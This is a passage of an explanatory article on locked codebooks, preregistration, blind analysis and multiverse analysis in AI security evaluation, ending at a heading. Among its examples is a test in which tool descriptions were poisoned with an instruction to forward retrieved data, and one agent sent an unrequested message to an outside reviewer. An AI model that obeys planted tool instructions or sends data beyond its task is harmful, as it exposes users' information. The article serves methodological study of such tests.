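# Pre-registered codebooks and locked analysis versions in AI security evaluation research

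## What it means to lock a codebook and a data census

Locking a codebook means fixing the written rules for sorting data into categories before anyone applies them, and keeping a dated copy. A data census lists every item eligible for the analysis, with its status and a reason for each item left out. Researchers use the two together when they re-read existing material instead of running new attacks. The practice comes from preregistration in medicine and psychology, where investigators deposit a plan before they collect data. There is no single standard for its use in AI security.

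Most of the material is text. Transcripts record what an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) wrote, which tools it called and what came back. Attack logs list attempts against a system and their outcomes. Incident reports describe failures in real use, and their writers may have seen only part of what happened. System cards are developers' descriptions of a model's tests and safeguards at release. Analysts also code published papers, for instance by noting how attack success was judged in each one. They have to sort all of this material into categories, and two careful readers can disagree about where a passage or a series of tool calls belongs.

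### One folder of transcripts

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) had records from a security test of AI agents and wanted to know how often the attack had worked. They had run four open-weight language models as agents with mock tools for looking up the weather or an inventory, reading an internal note and writing to an outbox. In some conditions, they poisoned the descriptions that tell the model what its tools do, adding an instruction to forward whatever the agent retrieved. The test produced 10,200 rows of results. The original grading showed successful attacks under the poisoned descriptions and none under the clean ones, which looked like a clear effect.

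Before recounting, Ahmed and Abbas had to define one observation, and they chose a distinct request instead of a row. The models ran without random sampling, so the same request always produced the same output. The 10,200 rows contained 180 distinct requests, each appearing between 11 and 162 times. Counting rows would have given the most-copied request almost fifteen times the weight of the least-copied one.

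For 84 of the 180 requests, including all 45 to the model Mistral-7B, the record did not meet the study's conditions for an interpretable run. Counting these runs as failed attacks would make Mistral look perfectly safe, while dropping them would shrink the denominator from 180 to 96. The study kept them on the list in a separate category, as neither safe nor compromised.

"Compromised" was harder to define. The original grader could label a run a successful attack if it came from a poisoned condition and the agent had used at least two tools, even when the user's task required both. An identical run in the clean condition could never receive that label. The new rules compare the agent's actions with what the task authorised, regardless of condition. For 58 requests with an attack label, the agent had done exactly what the user asked, and the number of requests with any attack label fell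 from 74 to 4.

One of those four is a partial success. The agent looked up the weather, as the user had asked, and then sent an unrequested message to an external reviewer. The message contained text about the weather, and the agent never opened the protected note. Under the new rules, this counts as an attempted hijack because the agent completed no forbidden objective that the rules had named in advance. Two reviewers, who read the records without knowing the condition, the model or any earlier label, both called it a successful attack. The transcript doesn't settle which reading is right, so someone has to write a rule for such cases.

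### The vocabulary

The table lists the terms for these decisions, each with an example from the same study. The examples of an amendment, a clarification and a deviation are hypothetical because Ahmed and Abbas did not register a plan for their re-reading.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | The written rules by which coders sort each item into categories, with definitions, examples and edge rules | Six outcome classes, from authorised completion to critical exploit, which a program checks in a set order |
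| Data census | The complete list of eligible items, with the status of each (included, excluded, missing) and the reason | All 180 requests, with the 84 invalid ones marked as such |
| Re-analysis | A new analysis of data that already exist | Grading the preserved runs a second time under new rules |
| Lock | A dated, fixed copy of a codebook, census or script, for later comparison with what the analysts used | The "v2" rules, frozen before the authors tabulated results by condition |
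| Analysis version | One numbered state of the codebook, census and scripts, from which a given set of results comes | v2, with the historical labels still on file beside it |
| Registration | Depositing a plan, with a date that others can check, before the work it governs | None |
| Amendment | An open change to the plan, under a new version number, before analysis of the data it affects | A v3 with a new rule for messages that carry no protected text, for use on runs nobody has yet coded |
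| Clarification | A rewording that makes a rule easier to apply and changes no item's code | A note that a tool call counts only if the software ran it, since v2 already works that way |
| Deviation | Any difference between the registered plan and what the analysts did | Moving the weather message to "success" because the reviewers did, while still reporting the result as v2 |

The distinction between a clarification and an amendment is the one most open to abuse, because new wording can change how items are coded without anyone intending it. A simple check is to code a sample under both wordings. If any item's code differs, the rewording is an amendment and needs a new version number.

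An amendment and a deviation can contain the same change but differ in timing and openness. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for how a model's persona drifts in long coding sessions, fixed its main analysis plan before data collection, then locked each extension of its panel in a separate amendment before collecting that extension's data. Three further analyses had no registration of their own, and the paper reports this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tests whether a rules file changes what coding agents do at a boundary, has two registrations, version 1.0 dated 11 October 2026 and version 2.0 dated 23 October. Its table of departures has nineteen rows, each measured against version 2.0 unless the row names version 1.0, so readers can tell which plan the study departed from.

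A lock can cover software as well as the codebook. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, began with an exploratory run, then locked the hypotheses, decision rules and exact analysis code for later campaigns before they ran.

Locking a codebook does not make it correct. The original grader in Ahmed and Abbas's campaign was frozen, hashed and fully reproducible, and they write that reproducibility "made the error exactly reproducible". The v2 rules are also open to question, since the two reviewers agreed with each other on all 96 requests they read but disagreed with v2 on four. Ahmed and Abbas left v2 unchanged and published the four cases, so the count can still be traced to one set of rules, and readers who prefer the reviewers' judgement can recalculate it.

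Plenty of good security research works without a lock. In *Batten the Hatches* (2026), an interview study of cybersecurity among military mariners, two researchers independently coded transcripts with a shared codebook that grew over successive rounds to 383 codes across 27 questions. They updated old codes as they went. Their agreement was high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.883, where 1 is perfect), and they judged a final pass over all the transcripts unnecessary. This approach suits a study that aims to find out what people talk about, since the categories are part of the finding. It would be a poor fit for measuring an attack success rate, which requires applying the same rule to every transcript. If the rule develops while coders are watching the count, the count may also influence the rule.

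### Where the practice comes from

In *HARKing* (1998), the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named that danger "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis that came out of the results as if it had come before them. Kerr cited survey evidence that at least some forms of this were common and widely thought improper, but conceded that whether the costs exceed the benefits was an open question, and it remains one. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, rejected Kerr's twelve potential costs as misconceived, lacking evidence or caused by something other than HARKing.

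Medicine adopted registration first, because sponsors of drug trials could hide the trials that went badly. *Registering transparency*, a history of trial registries, places the turning point in 2004, the year of the lawsuits over the antidepressant Paxil. That September, *Clinical Trial Registration* announced that the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would consider a trial only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry by the time patient enrolment began. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and earlier trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, calls registration before any participants are assigned a minimum best practice.

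The editors' list of required entries is much like a specification for the locks used in AI security evaluation research. It includes definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes, which serve the same purpose as a codebook, and eligibility criteria, which serve part of the purpose of a census. It has no entry for a statistical analysis plan.

According to Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017) in *Psychology's Renaissance*, a few largely coincidental events between 2010 and 2012 led experimental psychologists to see that their ordinary ways of collecting, analysing and reporting data made false positives too easy to publish. One response was the registered report, which Chambers (2013) introduced at the journal *Cortex* in *Registered Reports*. Authors submit their hypotheses, procedures and analysis steps before they run the study. Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal may accept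 the paper in principle. The authors then carry out the plan exactly, share their raw data and laboratory log, and go through a second review, in which the direction of the results does not affect publication. They may add unplanned analyses if they label them as unplanned. An ordinary registration does not include peer review, so a vague or mistaken plan can be filed unchallenged.

All of this rests on the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory work. An analysis is confirmatory if the analyst fixed it in advance, and exploratory if the analyst chose it after seeing data. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek and colleagues, 2017) calls these prediction and "postdiction", and argues that confident inference requires knowing which is which. The labels don't indicate quality, and *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* stresses that many important discoveries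 came out of exploratory analysis. The labels can also obscure the difference between stating a hypothesis beforehand and planning an analysis beforehand. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* observes that these are separate acts, though researchers often equate them. For coded security data the planning matters more, because a count of successful attacks may test no hypothesis and still depend on when the analyst chose the rule for counting them.

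Researchers disagree about how much registration achieves. Devezer and colleagues argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that valid statistical inference does not require it. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024) compared psychology studies with and without registration. They found benefits for statistical power and impact, but no robust evidence that registration prevents Kerr's problem or p-hacking (trying analyses until one reaches significance). These results concern whole psychology studies and apply to AI security only by analogy, but they are still a reason to treat a lock as a way to check an analyst's choices, not as proof that the choices were good.

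### When the data already exist

A trial's investigators can write their plan before any data exist, but in a re-analysis the transcripts already exist, so registration can precede only the coding. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, point out that the dates on the data files then cannot show whether the analyst wrote the plan before looking at the data. The attacks, the number of runs and the logging are already fixed. The analyst can still choose which items to count and how to code and analyse them, which is why the codebook and the census matter so much.

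The analyst also has to record in the plan what they have already seen. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) provides a 25-question template for this, which the Center for Open Science made an official template on its registration platform. Each author gives the date they downloaded and first opened the data, what they have published or presented from them, and what they know about them from any source, including other people's papers. They also list relevant work by close colleagues, because colleagues can pass on what they know about the data.

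Several of the template's questions amount to a census. They cover exclusions, missing data and outliers, and each requires a new expected sample size. The worked example starts with 10,317 survey participants and accounts for the losses until 1,358 remain for its first analysis. The template is weaker on coding. It uses "codebook" in the survey researcher's sense, a description of the variables in a dataset, and none of its questions covers how coders will sort free text. The same platform has a separate form for qualitative research, and an AI security team that re-reads transcripts needs parts of both.

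The two groups of template writers disagree about how much prior knowledge of the data rules out a confirmatory analysis. Mertens and Krypotos hold that an analyst who has examined even one relevant variable already knows part of the pattern, and that analyses of previously explored data are, strictly speaking, exploratory. Van den Akker and colleagues are more lenient. They hold that direct knowledge of the relationship under test rules out a confirmatory analysis of those data, but that indirect knowledge does not, as long as researchers disclose it. The difference matters in AI security because the analyst has often read the paper that reported the original attack rate. That reading may already be disqualifying under the strict view, while under the lenient view it depends on whether the new question is so close to the old one that the published rate reveals the answer.

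Analysts can do more than promise that they have not looked at the data. Mertens and Krypotos suggest asking the data's administrator to document when access began, running the full analysis on simulated data first, or handing the work to an independent group. Van den Akker and colleagues add masking, in which a colleague relabels the experimental conditions or adds noise to the outcome so that the analyst can inspect the data without seeing the effect. Relabelling is easy to adapt to transcripts, since someone outside the coding team can remove the model's name, the condition and the old grade, much as happened for the two reviewers who checked the v2 rules. Prior access is harder to rule out for public attack logs, because nobody can document that an analyst never opened a file that anyone can download.

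By either standard, the re-reading in Ahmed and Abbas is exploratory, since they had run the campaign and studied its failure before they wrote the new rules. They call it post hoc themselves. The lock still stopped them from adjusting the rules once they could see how the new counts fell across clean and poisoned conditions. In other studies, such cases call for finer labels than "registered" and "unregistered". *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests detectors for the moment a recruited agent gives in, includes a table of what was fixed for each analysis and when. One entry is marked "Pre-registered" and two others "Newly fixed, previously inspected", meaning that the plan was new but the data had already been examined.

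## The statistical argument for fixing coding rules first

Suppose an analyst has stored transcripts from a security test with 200 attack attempts on each of two AI models, and wants to report which model is easier to compromise. In this hypothetical test, 40 attempts against model A clearly succeeded, 116 clearly failed, and 24 partly succeeded (for example, the agent started the forbidden task but never finished it). In the other 20, the test harness, which is the software that runs the attacks, crashed. Against model B, 50 attempts clearly succeeded, 6 partly succeeded, 144 failed, and the harness never crashed.

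To turn these counts into an attack success rate, the analyst has to decide whether a partial success counts as a success and whether crashed runs stay in the denominator.

| Coding rule | Model A | Model B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear successes only, all runs | 40/200 = 20% | 50/200 = 25% | B |
| Partial successes counted, all runs | 64/200 = 32% | 56/200 = 28% | A |
| Clear successes only, crashes excluded | 40/180 = 22.2% | 50/200 = 25% | B |
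| Partial successes counted, crashes excluded | 64/180 = 35.6% | 56/200 = 28% | A |

Model A's rate ranges from 20% to 35.6% on the same transcripts, and changing the rule for partial success reverses the ranking. With half credit for each partial success, the models nearly tie, at 26% for A and 26.5% for B. Excluding the crashes changes A's rate but not the ranking. Counting all 20 crashes as compromises would also reverse the strict ranking, since A's rate would rise to 30%, above B's 25%.

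Each rule is defensible. Someone worried about stolen data may care only about completed attacks, while a developer looking for early signs of weakness would also want to count partial ones.

None of the four gaps in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a careful analyst would hesitate to rank the models. More data would not settle the ranking. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, and crashes kept in the denominator, the gap would be significant under both rules, but B would be more vulnerable under the strict rule and A under the lenient one. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which attacks succeed, but not for the choice of rule.

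### False positives

The choice of rule also matters when there is no real difference to find. A false positive is a test result that indicates a difference where none exists, and researchers usually accept a 5% chance of one per test. If that chance is a, the probability that k independent tests produce no false positives is (1 − a)^k, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^k. For ten tests at a = 0.05, this is about 40%.

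The formula overstates the risk for alternative scorings of the same runs, because they are not independent. Model A's 40 clear successes count under both the strict and the lenient rule, and its failures count under neither. Only the 24 partial successes are scored differently, and the two scores have a correlation of about 0.73 across A's 200 runs. Testing two correlated scorings carries a risk between 5%, the figure for identical scorings, and 9.75%, the figure for independent ones.

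Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulation to measure how correlation between tests affects the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect, each with two conditions of 20 observations. For each sample, they tested two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, and the average of the two. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of samples, while the formula for independent tests gives 14.3%.

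But the same researcher could also add ten observations per condition if the first test was not significant, control for gender, or drop one of three conditions. With all four freedoms, the false-positive rate reached 60.7%. This figure applies to small experiments with normally distributed data and does not estimate the error rate of a transcript study.

Simmons and colleagues rejected a stricter significance threshold as a remedy because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding, and because the size of the correction would be another choice.

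### Why good faith is not enough

Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with a wish for a significant result, rather than to dishonesty. They checked roughly 30 articles to see how researchers decided which reaction times were too fast to include. Some researchers set the cutoff at 100 milliseconds, others at 150, 200 or 300, and others used a percentage or a number of standard deviations. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so researchers can easily justify whichever one gives the better result.

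To show how far this can go, they ran a real experiment and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but it omitted a third song, many other measures, and the fact that they had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which p rose to 0.33.

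The same problem can arise when an analyst runs only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) use T(y; φ) for a test fixed in advance, where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about coding, exclusion and comparison. If those choices depend on the data, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). The p-value then loses its usual meaning, which assumes that the analyst would have run the same test on any other data that chance might have produced.

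In the two-model example, an analyst who expects A to be weaker applies the strict rule, gets 20% for A and 25% for B, and returns to the transcripts to see what went wrong. The 24 partial successes against A look serious, so counting them seems an obvious correction. If the strict count had matched the analyst's expectation, the analyst would have had little reason to reopen the transcripts. The published paper contains one analysis with one sensible rule, and the analyst can truthfully say that they did not search for a preferred result.

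Gelman and Loken found this kind of flexibility in two papers on the menstrual cycle, published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both papers reported significant results. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing for significance, but argue that different data could have led them to another, equally reasonable comparison.

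They also say that such flexibility would matter much less if real differences and samples were large and measurement error was small. This is partly reassuring for security data. If an attack succeeds clearly in 2% of runs against one model and 90% against another, no rule for partial success will reverse the order. But A and B show that a large sample is not enough, because when two rules measure different things, more runs make each answer more precise without resolving the difference between them.

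### The choices in experiments with AI agents

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, June 2026) lists 31 such choices in seven groups. The paper concerns behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants, for instance in economic games, but a security test of an agent involves most of the same steps.

Vaccaro explicitly matches three practices to those known from human studies: optional stopping (collecting data until the result looks right), outcome switching and selective reporting. The other matches in the table come from choices that Simmons and colleagues and Gelman and Loken describe, or from Vaccaro's remarks on experimental stimuli. The last column applies the list to stored runs.

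| Group | Examples | Counterpart in human studies | Open in a re-analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family, version, temperature, token budget | Choosing which conditions to report, in part | Only which stored models to include |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, number of agents | No close counterpart | No |
| Prompt engineering | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Wording of stimuli, which researchers usually fix before collecting data | No |
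| Experimental design | Tasks, items, number of runs | Optional stopping | Only which tasks and items to include |
| Response processing | Coding scheme, refusals, validity thresholds, retries | Rules for coding and exclusion | Yes, except retries |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, aggregation, statistical test, outliers | Outcome switching, choice of control variables | Yes |
| Reporting | Omitted models or prompts, undisclosed pilots | Selective reporting, HARKing | Yes |

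An analyst has fewer choices to make in a re-analysis than in a new experiment, and a codebook or a census can settle most of them. Vaccaro's entry on coding describes the case of the partial successes, in which the analyst changes the coding scheme after seeing which interpretation supports the hypothesis.

The problem is worse when experiments are cheap to repeat. Human studies leave researchers many choices, but the cost of recruiting and paying participants discourages them from trying many variations. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments with agents are both cheap and flexible. Vaccaro's demonstration, with 2,430 versions of one experiment, produced results in opposite directions. Re-scoring stored transcripts with a language model as judge can be even cheaper, because nobody has to run the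 agents again.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds to run. Vaccaro replies that a cheap experiment is also cheap to repeat until it gives the desired result, and that readers never see the earlier attempts. Vaccaro compares this to meta-analysis, where analysts can easily rework the existing literature. Registries for meta-analyses have still won wide support because analysts have flexibility in what they include and how they analyse it. Meta-analysis is also the closest parallel to an audit of published security evaluations.

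Publishing code, as machine learning researchers already do, does not replace pre-registration. It lets anyone rerun the final analysis, but it does not show which prompts, models and parsing rules the researchers tried and dropped. Vaccaro's proposed template requires that history, including how many prompt versions the team tested. It also requires exact model versions, verbatim prompts, the treatment of refused or malformed responses, and the prompt and version of any model used as a judge. Teams may change the study design after a pilot if they wrote the rule for doing so beforehand, such as a rule to add harder items if accuracy exceeds 90%.

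### Objections to registration

Locking a codebook does not fix bad definitions. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, a short critique by Szollosi, Donkin and others, argues that the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model fits the underlying theory. It argues that preregistration does little to improve a weak fit, and that there is little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories. Similarly, if a codebook defines "compromise" in a way that matches no harm anyone cares about, locking that definition will not help.

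Donkin and Szollosi add in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that bias enters well before registration, when a researcher chooses the question and designs the study. They are responding to the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who defends a narrower aim for registration. He argues that it keeps researchers from unwittingly bending results towards a favoured hypothesis, and that critics should say how else to achieve this. Donkin and Szollosi accept that registration guards against bias in interpreting a statistic, but consider this bias irrelevant to good science. That position is hard to maintain for an attack success rate, where the rule for coding 30 ambiguous transcripts can determine which model looks safer. They are right, though, that researchers need to justify the definition itself, and locking it does not justify it.

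Locking a plan can even do harm. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that a strict reading of registration can bind researchers to a faulty plan, and that departing from it may make their conclusions more valid. Amending the plan openly solves much of this problem, but it does not ensure that the new rule is an improvement.

Analysts also cannot lock decisions they have not foreseen. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites van Drimmelen and colleagues, who observed medical researchers working on a registered clinical trial. The researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, and could not have registered choices they did not know they were making. Transcripts contain many unforeseen cases, such as the message in Ahmed and Abbas's study that went to an outsider but contained no protected text.

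Some researchers worry more that fixing the rules first may limit discovery. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, because they learned so much by looking at the data. A security analyst who reads transcripts may notice a kind of attack that no codebook anticipated. Vaccaro gives the usual reply, that registration allows any amount of exploration as long as researchers label it. The rules do allow this, but publishing incentives can discourage it. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022) note in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* that registered studies report null results more often, and that null results are harder to publish and attract fewer citations.

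Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken suggest exploring first and then running a registered replication. Nosek, Spies and Motyl, whom they cite, found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the experiment with a fixed analysis. They estimated that the replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was p = 0.59. For security tests, the equivalent is a fresh set of runs, which is often feasible for an open-weight model but impossible for a past incident or a withdrawn model.

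The most serious objection to pre-registering a re-analysis is that the analyst may already know the data. Gelman and Loken, who often work with public data on elections and opinion, say that registering analyses of data they know so well would be "close to meaningless". Baldwin and colleagues think that committing to a plan probably still reduces questionable practices, but warn that registration can also give a study undeserved credibility. They would like data holders to run an electronic checkout system that records who opened which data and when.

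Registration is also open to abuse. Baldwin and colleagues cite Mathieu and colleagues, who checked 323 clinical trials published in leading journals in 2008 and found that 45 (13.9%) had been registered only after the study was complete. Maziarz describes a subtler problem, "pre-hacking", in which researchers choose a design likely to contradict the existing literature and then register it. A security team could similarly register a codebook with a definition of success that it expects to make a rival's defence look weak, and then follow that codebook exactly.

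The evidence on whether registration works is mixed, and much depends on how detailed the registration is. Maziarz reports that Brodeur and colleagues, who studied field experiments in economics, concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, a reply from supporters, concedes that making decisions before an analysis takes practice, and claims the more modest benefit of reducing unnoticed flexibility. For a coding study, that benefit depends on how many coding decisions the codebook settles. A registration that lists "attack success" as a measure without defining partial success would leave the ranking of A and B as open as before.

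### Blind analysis

Physicists often deal with the same problem by hiding the answer from the analyst. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case in which Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he asked his machinist to choose one near 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the true angle only after he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

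Modern versions do this in software. In the KTeV experiment, the fitting program added a secret constant to the result and sometimes reversed its sign. The physicists could choose their data samples and corrections without knowing the answer, or even which way each change moved it. Roodman's reason for these precautions also applies to coding. Several cut-offs for selecting data may be equally good, yet give results that differ by about as much as the statistical uncertainty. An analyst who can see those results may unintentionally favour one.

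Blinding can also expose doubtful choices about which experimental runs to include. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that a group claiming to have discovered free quarks had corrected its raw data in several ways and chosen which runs to accept. He suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks. The story is suggestive, though the group may have had other reasons to stop.

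A colleague could mix the transcripts of all 400 runs and remove the models' names. The coders would find 30 partial successes and 20 crashes, and would write rules for both without knowing that 24 of the partial successes and all the crashes came from A. *Flexible Yet Fair*, by Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, argues that the main advantage of blinding over registration alone is that the analyst can adapt to surprises in the data while the result stays hidden. It recommends combining blinding with registration. A model's style, or an error message specific to one harness, may still reveal which model produced a transcript.

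*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* studied 120 teams that analysed the same dataset. Of these, 61 registered a plan and 59 developed theirs on an altered version of the data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and on fewer points when they did. Both methods took about the same time. This is good evidence that blinding helps analysts write plans they can follow, although the study did not involve coding text.

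Physicists try to change nothing in a blinded analysis once they have seen the result, but small errors do turn up. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* is a psychology study that used both registration and blinding. While still blinded, the analyst departed slightly from the plan to fix an inconsistency in it. After unblinding, the researchers found and corrected a typo in the code that labelled the stimuli. They regard both analyses as confirmatory, which seems fair for an unambiguous typo but would be harder to accept for a revised definition of partial success.

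### Held-out data

An analyst can also develop the codebook on some of the runs and apply it to the rest. Baldwin and colleagues describe randomly setting aside a moderate share of the data, such as 35%, for exploration, then registering a plan and testing it on the remainder. Vaccaro observes that behavioural experiments with agents often have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. Analysts can still hold back some stored transcripts, provided that nobody has already read them all.

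Splitting the runs makes the estimate less precise. If the analyst set aside 70 of the 200 runs against A, the standard error of a 20% success rate would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 percentage points, and only about 16 of the 24 partial successes would remain for the final count. Both parts also come from the same test, so a rule that works on the second part may still fail on another attack or harness. In data with duplicates, like Ahmed and Abbas's, a random split by row would put copies of the same request in both parts, so the analyst has to split by request.

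Physicists differ on whether to include the exploratory data in the final result. Roodman describes fixing the method on a sub-sample and then applying it to the full sample. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) requires the exploratory data to be left out of the final result for an analysis to count as fully blind. The stricter rule suits a codebook better, because coders will have written its rules for edge cases to fit particular transcripts in the exploratory data.

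### Reporting every plausible rule

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists all the defensible choices, runs every combination and reports all the results instead of choosing a single rule. The table for models A and B is a very small example, and it shows that the ranking depends on how partial successes are counted. A reader who knows which kind of success matters for their purpose can pick the relevant row.

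Analysts choose which rules to include, so one who wants A to look safe could include many strict rules and few lenient ones. Van den Akker and colleagues therefore recommend registering the multiverse as well. Baldwin and colleagues warn that multiverse analysis treats every combination as equally valid, so poor choices can distort the overall results. The method can also hide a disagreement about meaning. For example, the four rates for A average 27.4%, but that average has no useful interpretation.

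Applying several coding rules to transcripts takes a lot of work if coders have to reread them for each rule. Coders can avoid most of this rereading by recording the finer categories (clear success, partial success, crash and failure) and combining them later in the analysis script. The locked analysis version can then specify one combination as the main result and list the others that the authors will report, before anyone knows which model each transcript came from.

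## Experiments that measure how scoring choices change results

Models A and B are fictional, so they show only that a coding rule can reverse a ranking. Three studies from 2026 measured how much scoring choices change results on real model outputs. One compared two graders on the same answers, one tested whether a convenient result still held with a different model, and one re-read every record behind a published evaluation of a security tool.

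### Two graders, one set of answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether scaffolds, software that wraps a model and reorganises its task, change how safely the model behaves. The study appeared in March, with a revised version in October. It gave six models the same 2,617 benchmark questions in four ways: directly, in a reasoning loop with simple tools, with a second copy of the model as critic, and through "map-reduce", where the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal (turning down harmful requests but not harmless ones).

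This design yields 62,808 responses, and the October version analyses 60,112 of them. It excludes the other 2,696: 625 were empty, the grader failed on 5, a provider served 2,000 from the wrong Gemini model, and 66 had a stored prompt that belonged to another question. Models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% under map-reduce. The rates for the other two scaffolds were within a percentage point of the rate for direct questioning.

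Most questions had a list of answer options, so a program could read the answers. The 11,622 responses about refusal were free text, and the registered plan used a language model to judge whether each one was a refusal. An earlier version of the paper instead used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The two graders agree poorly on the same responses, with a kappa of 0.35, and several findings depend on which one the analyst uses.

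| Exploratory finding | Keyword grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate of information leaks in sub-questions | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Another finding, that the models have three distinct types of safety architecture, held up under the judge's grading for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones. By Gringras's count, the keyword grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. The paper lists the drop in agreement as reversed, though it disappeared rather than changing sign. Gringras suggests that the keyword grader mistakes long reasoning for partial compliance. Scaffolds tend to produce such reasoning, so the errors would fall mainly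 on one side of the comparison. Ahmed and Abbas's original grader had a similarly one-sided fault.

The judge is probably closer to the truth, but the evidence for that comes from other models rather than human graders. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the judge on 94.7% of 3,451 rows. GPT-5.2 re-scored a sample of about 50 refusal responses and reached a kappa of only 0.493.

Excluding unreadable answers from the denominator can also change the direction of a result. When Gemini ran in the reasoning loop, 3.4% of its multiple-choice responses contained no readable answer. The loop lowers Gemini's score by 1.6 points if those responses count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

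A smaller experiment in the same paper tested five models on 220 items, each asked both as multiple choice and as an open question. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% on multiple choice to 53.3% on open questions, and the leader changed. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 57.1% to 42.1% on multiple choice but trailed it 60.0% to 75.0% on open questions. Only the open answers needed a model judge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the grading.

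These benchmarks measure ordinary safety behaviour rather than resistance to attack, but the same grading problem arises wherever a program decides from free text whether a model complied.

### How a specification curve works

To see which other choices the map-reduce result depends on, Gringras used specification curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020. It is a form of multiverse analysis that puts the results in order of size, so that readers can see which choices push the estimate up or down. It goes as follows:

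1. List the choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Gringras listed 29, in five groups: scoring, statistical model, data, the cleaning of responses before scoring, and configuration.
2. Select the choices to vary, and the options for each. The main curve varies three: which benchmarks to include (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but refusal), which models to include (all six, all but Claude Opus, or all but DeepSeek), and whether unreadable answers count as unsafe or drop out.
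3. Combine every option with every other. Here that gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications.
4. Run the same regression on each specification and record the effect.
5. Sort the effects by size and plot them above a grid that marks the choices behind each one.

The effect is an odds ratio. The odds of a safe answer are about 3.15 to 1 at 75.9% safe and about 2.18 to 1 at 68.6%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.69, which is below 1, so map-reduce lowers the odds. The study's regression, which adjusts for the model and the benchmark, gives a ratio of 0.64.

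Across the 18 specifications, the ratio for map-reduce runs from 0.51 to 0.73 and is always statistically significant, so map-reduce looks harmful under every combination of these three choices. A wider exploratory curve covers 384 specifications built from nine choices and five models. Map-reduce appears in 256 of them, and the ratio is below 1 in 249 of those 256.

The result for the critic scaffold is less stable. The main analysis finds a small but significant loss of safety, with a ratio of 0.95, while 74.2% of specifications in the exploratory curve show a significant gain in safety. An analyst could report a significant effect in either direction and still describe the method accurately.

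A specification curve can look more convincing than it is. The 18 specifications reuse most of the same responses, so their results are not independent confirmations. The method's inventors address this with a joint test, which generates many datasets without the effect and checks how often chance alone gives an equally extreme curve. Gringras had registered 500 permutations for such a test and between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, but reports neither a joint test nor a curve of that size.

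The specification curve also cannot reveal an error outside the listed choices. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The program that extracted answers looked for a single capital letter, so when a response began "I can determine that...", it recorded "I" as the model's answer. The bug affected the two frameworks unequally because one produced long sentences and the other single letters. Fixing it cut the gap to 15 points. The curve gave no sign of the bug, which Gringras found by reading the raw outputs.

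### What the scaffolding study registered

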